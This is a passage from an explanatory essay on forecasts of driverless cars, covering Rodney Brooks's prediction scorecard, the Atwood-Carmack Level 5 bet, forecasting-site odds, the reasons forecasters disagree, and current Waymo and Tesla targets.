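Brooks disputes the third score. He accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he predicted for 2032, but objects that remote staff help the cars and that pickups are less flexible than with a human driver. The first objection is weak, since a taxi that gets remote advice is still driverless. He has a better case on pickups, because he had specified arbitrary locations, and in two dozen rides in 2025 Waymo chose where to collect him and rarely dropped him right at his house. But most people would call that a driverless taxi service, and it came much sooner than he expected.

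Brooks is harder on himself elsewhere. He wrote that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, and now calls this far too optimistic because they will fall well short. Taken literally, a "no earlier than" prediction can't be too optimistic. Someone who makes only such predictions in a slow-moving field will be right most of the time, so his good record is better evidence of sound judgment about delays than of an ability to predict when things will happen.

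The same scorecard includes 20 predictions by executives, collected in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks found that none of those had come true, even late.

Brooks's newer predictions cover the decade from 2026 through 2035. He says that Waymo and Zoox will decide whether driverless cars succeed in the US, and that "No one else matters". He thought a Tesla without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment" and might never come. Eight months later, Tesla put the Cybercab into commercial service. This looks like a clear miss because the cars carry paying passengers, although Brooks could reply that about 1,000 cars in one city are not a realistic deployment.

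Brooks also predicts that the rate of human intervention will decide whether the services make money. He reports a belief that the cars need help every few miles. California's count of one assisted stop every 206 miles suggests a much lower rate, though some help may not involve a stop. Miles driven without passengers seem to be a bigger threat to profits than human intervention.

### A $10,000 bet on Level 5

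In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* (2022), Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, announced a bet with John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*. Carmack wins if "completely autonomous self-driving cars meeting SAE J3016 level 5" are commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030. The loser gives $10,000, perhaps adjusted for inflation, to a charity of the winner's choice.

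Under the terms Atwood gives, the car must do all the driving, with no attention from anyone inside, in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies. "Major cities" means any of the ten most populous in the US. He bet against because he thinks everyone underestimates how hard the problem is, though he says he would be delighted to lose.

Waymo already takes passengers around Los Angeles, Phoenix and Houston without requiring their attention. This doesn't win the bet for Carmack, because those cars work only in limited areas and are therefore Level 4. He could win with a car offered only in Phoenix if it could also handle a farm road in Maine in January and the company kept it in Phoenix for business reasons. This might be hard to prove, and the two men named no judge.

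The bet doesn't require anyone to sell the car to private owners, so its terms are in one way easier to meet than the near-term version of the driving-anywhere claim, but its deadline is a year earlier. With just over three years left and no company offering a Level 5 ride anywhere, Atwood is the clear favorite.

### Odds on forecasting sites

Forecasting sites collect probabilities from volunteers and later check them against events. On Metaculus, 198 people answered *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015) and put the chance at 35%. The event didn't happen, but that doesn't make the forecast a bad one, since an event with a 35% chance should fail to happen about two times in three. The volunteers were much more cautious than Musk, who had forecast complete autonomy that same month.

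Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* (2020) estimate when each level will be commercially available. As of about September 2025, their median estimate for Level 5 was August 2029.

Manifold, where people trade with play money, has a stricter question. To count, a Level 5 car must be available to ordinary consumers in the US and Europe for not much more than an expensive car costs, which the question's author put at about $200,000 in 2024. A taxi service doesn't count, and neither does a car that works only in certain cities. The author later added in a comment on Manifold that the car must drive at least as well as people do. It may keep its steering wheel. In June 2025, Manifold's *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?* showed these odds:

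| Available by the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% |
| 2028 | 31% |
| 2030 | 57% |
| 2032 | 72% |
| 2034 | 85% |
| 2036 | 86% |
| 2040 | 90% |

The 57% forecast for 2030 looks much too high. A company would have to go from selling no such car to selling one on two continents in about four years. The industry managers in McKinsey's 2025 survey were far less optimistic about private cars.

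The odds also seem inconsistent. These traders put the chance that no such car arrives by the end of 2032 at 28%. In that case, their odds give it a 46% chance (13 in 28) of arriving in the next two years. If it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2034, its chance over the following two years drops to 7% (1 in 15). It is hard to think of a reason for such a large drop, so the later figures probably reflect a lack of trading more than anyone's considered view.

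Metaculus' *When will 5%, 10%, and 20% of the US population have access* (2024), which covers Level 4 as well as Level 5, is a better question for large-scale service. Five percent is about 17 million people. Far more people than that live in the metropolitan areas Waymo serves, but its cars cover only part of each area, so the answer depends on what counts as access.

### Why they disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what "self-driving" means. Brooks recalls that a "self-driving car" once meant a family car that could take its owner anywhere, whereas people now use the term for a taxi service. Musk uses "full self-driving" even more loosely. In February 2019 he described three steps: a car that can do everything under supervision, one that can do it without supervision, and one that regulators also accept. A forecast of full self-driving could be right for the first step but wrong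 by years for the third.

Cummings said in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that "There is no such thing as truly self-driving cars", because remote operators watch over all of them. Two weeks earlier, McDowell (2026) wrote that Waymo's self-driving cars were operating in about a dozen US cities. Both accept that the cars have no driver on board, and Waymo openly employs people to help them. They differ on whether a car with such help should be called self-driving.

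The forecasters also start from different evidence. People who build the cars see them improve every month and expect the trend to continue. Google had cars that drove well on many roads in 2012, so it was natural to think the rest would take a few years. Outsiders such as Brooks look at how long earlier promises took to fulfill. Builders also have a commercial reason to name early dates, which help attract investors and buyers. Tesla began charging $3,000 for its "Full Self-Driving Capability" option in 2016, years before it had a car that could drive without supervision. Musk has conceded that critics have a fair point about his promises, because "sometimes they're not on time", according to Autocar's *Elon Musk claims Tesla will have robotaxis on roads by 2020*.

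The record of delay is the better guide of the two, but it can also mislead. In January 2026, Brooks had good reason to distrust another Tesla date, yet the Cybercab arrived that year. Past delays also don't provide a fixed correction, since Brin's five years became eight and Musk's two years for a car without controls became more than seven.

The hardest disagreement to settle is about how fast engineers can eliminate rare failures. Pratt said in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2016 CES* (2016) that the industry had been measuring reliability in millions of miles and needed "trillion-mile reliability" for full autonomy. That is a millionfold improvement, or six tenfold steps. Starting from 2016, the date depends entirely on the time each step takes:

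| Years per tenfold improvement | Trillion-mile reliability in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2022 |
| 2 | 2028 |
| 5 | 2046 |
| 10 | 2076 |

Two people can agree on the goal and on the state of the technology and still make forecasts half a century apart. The top row would fit Musk's view in 2019, and the bottom row happens to be close to Shladover's date. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's Autopilot AI team, estimated in an October 2025 interview that the team had made two or three tenfold steps in about five years. At that pace, six steps would take 10 to 15 years. He still considered self-driving cars nowhere near finished and doubted that services such as Waymo's were economical yet.

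No fleet is close to a trillion miles between failures. Waymo's taxi service still works because people outside the cars handle the cases the software can't. Pratt also doubted that the public would accept a machine only twice as safe as people. Many riders have so far accepted driverless cars with an imperfect record, though Cruise lost its permits after a single badly handled crash. Pratt's standard is far stricter than a city taxi needs, though it may be right for a car that can go anywhere without help.

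### Whether large AI models have changed the dates

Large learned models could speed up those steps, because after training on huge amounts of video and text they may recognize a flooded road or a fallen mattress even if no test car has encountered one. The skeptics are not persuaded. Brooks wrote at length about large language models in January 2026 but left his later dates for self-driving cars unchanged. Cummings warned in September that neural networks can give different answers to the same question, which makes their performance unpredictable in fields such as transportation. Koopman suspects that relying on one large trained system makes known failures harder to fix.

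Brooks describes an encounter that such a model would have to handle. In November 2025, a FedEx driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet on the steep street outside Brooks's house when an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Brooks blocked it on foot three times. He says any human driver would have seen what was happening and turned around. The Waymo eventually turned around, and he infers that it had called for remote help.

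The best evidence on the other side is how fast Waymo has entered new cities. It operated in five at the end of 2025 and promised five more in 2026, and by November it had added at least eight. It could hardly have done that if every city required years of separate engineering. Better models may explain the speed, but so may new funding and years of preparation, and Waymo has published nothing that separates their effects. Its cars also had trouble with freeway roadworks again in 2026.

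Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expects the taxi business as a whole to change more slowly. In September 2025 he said Uber would have more human drivers for the next five to seven years and that lost jobs would become "a real issue" in 10 to 15 years, according to Slashdot's *Uber CEO Says Robotaxis Could Displace Drivers in 10 To 15 Years* (2025). His forecast is compatible with large-scale robotaxi service in the near term, because ride-hailing is big enough for robotaxis to reach ten million rides a week while the number of human drivers is still growing.

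### Current company targets

Some company targets are still much more reliable than others. Waymo beat its target for new cities, but it will almost certainly miss the million paid rides a week that its co-CEO expected by the end of 2026.

Tesla has the more ambitious plans and the worse record. In October 2025, Musk said the company would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November he was talking about doubling the fleet, which Brooks puts at 30. Tesla also wanted to start robotaxi services in six other metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, but Brooks says it started none. Its current plans depend on building millions of Cybercabs, about a thousand times as many as it is deploying in Austin.

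Targets for private cars have become more modest. Waymo and Toyota said in April 2025 that they would explore putting Waymo's technology into privately owned cars, but set no date for selling one. Ford once promised taxis without steering wheels by 2021, and GM promised them by 2019. Both now aim for private cars in 2028 that still rely on a human as a fallback.
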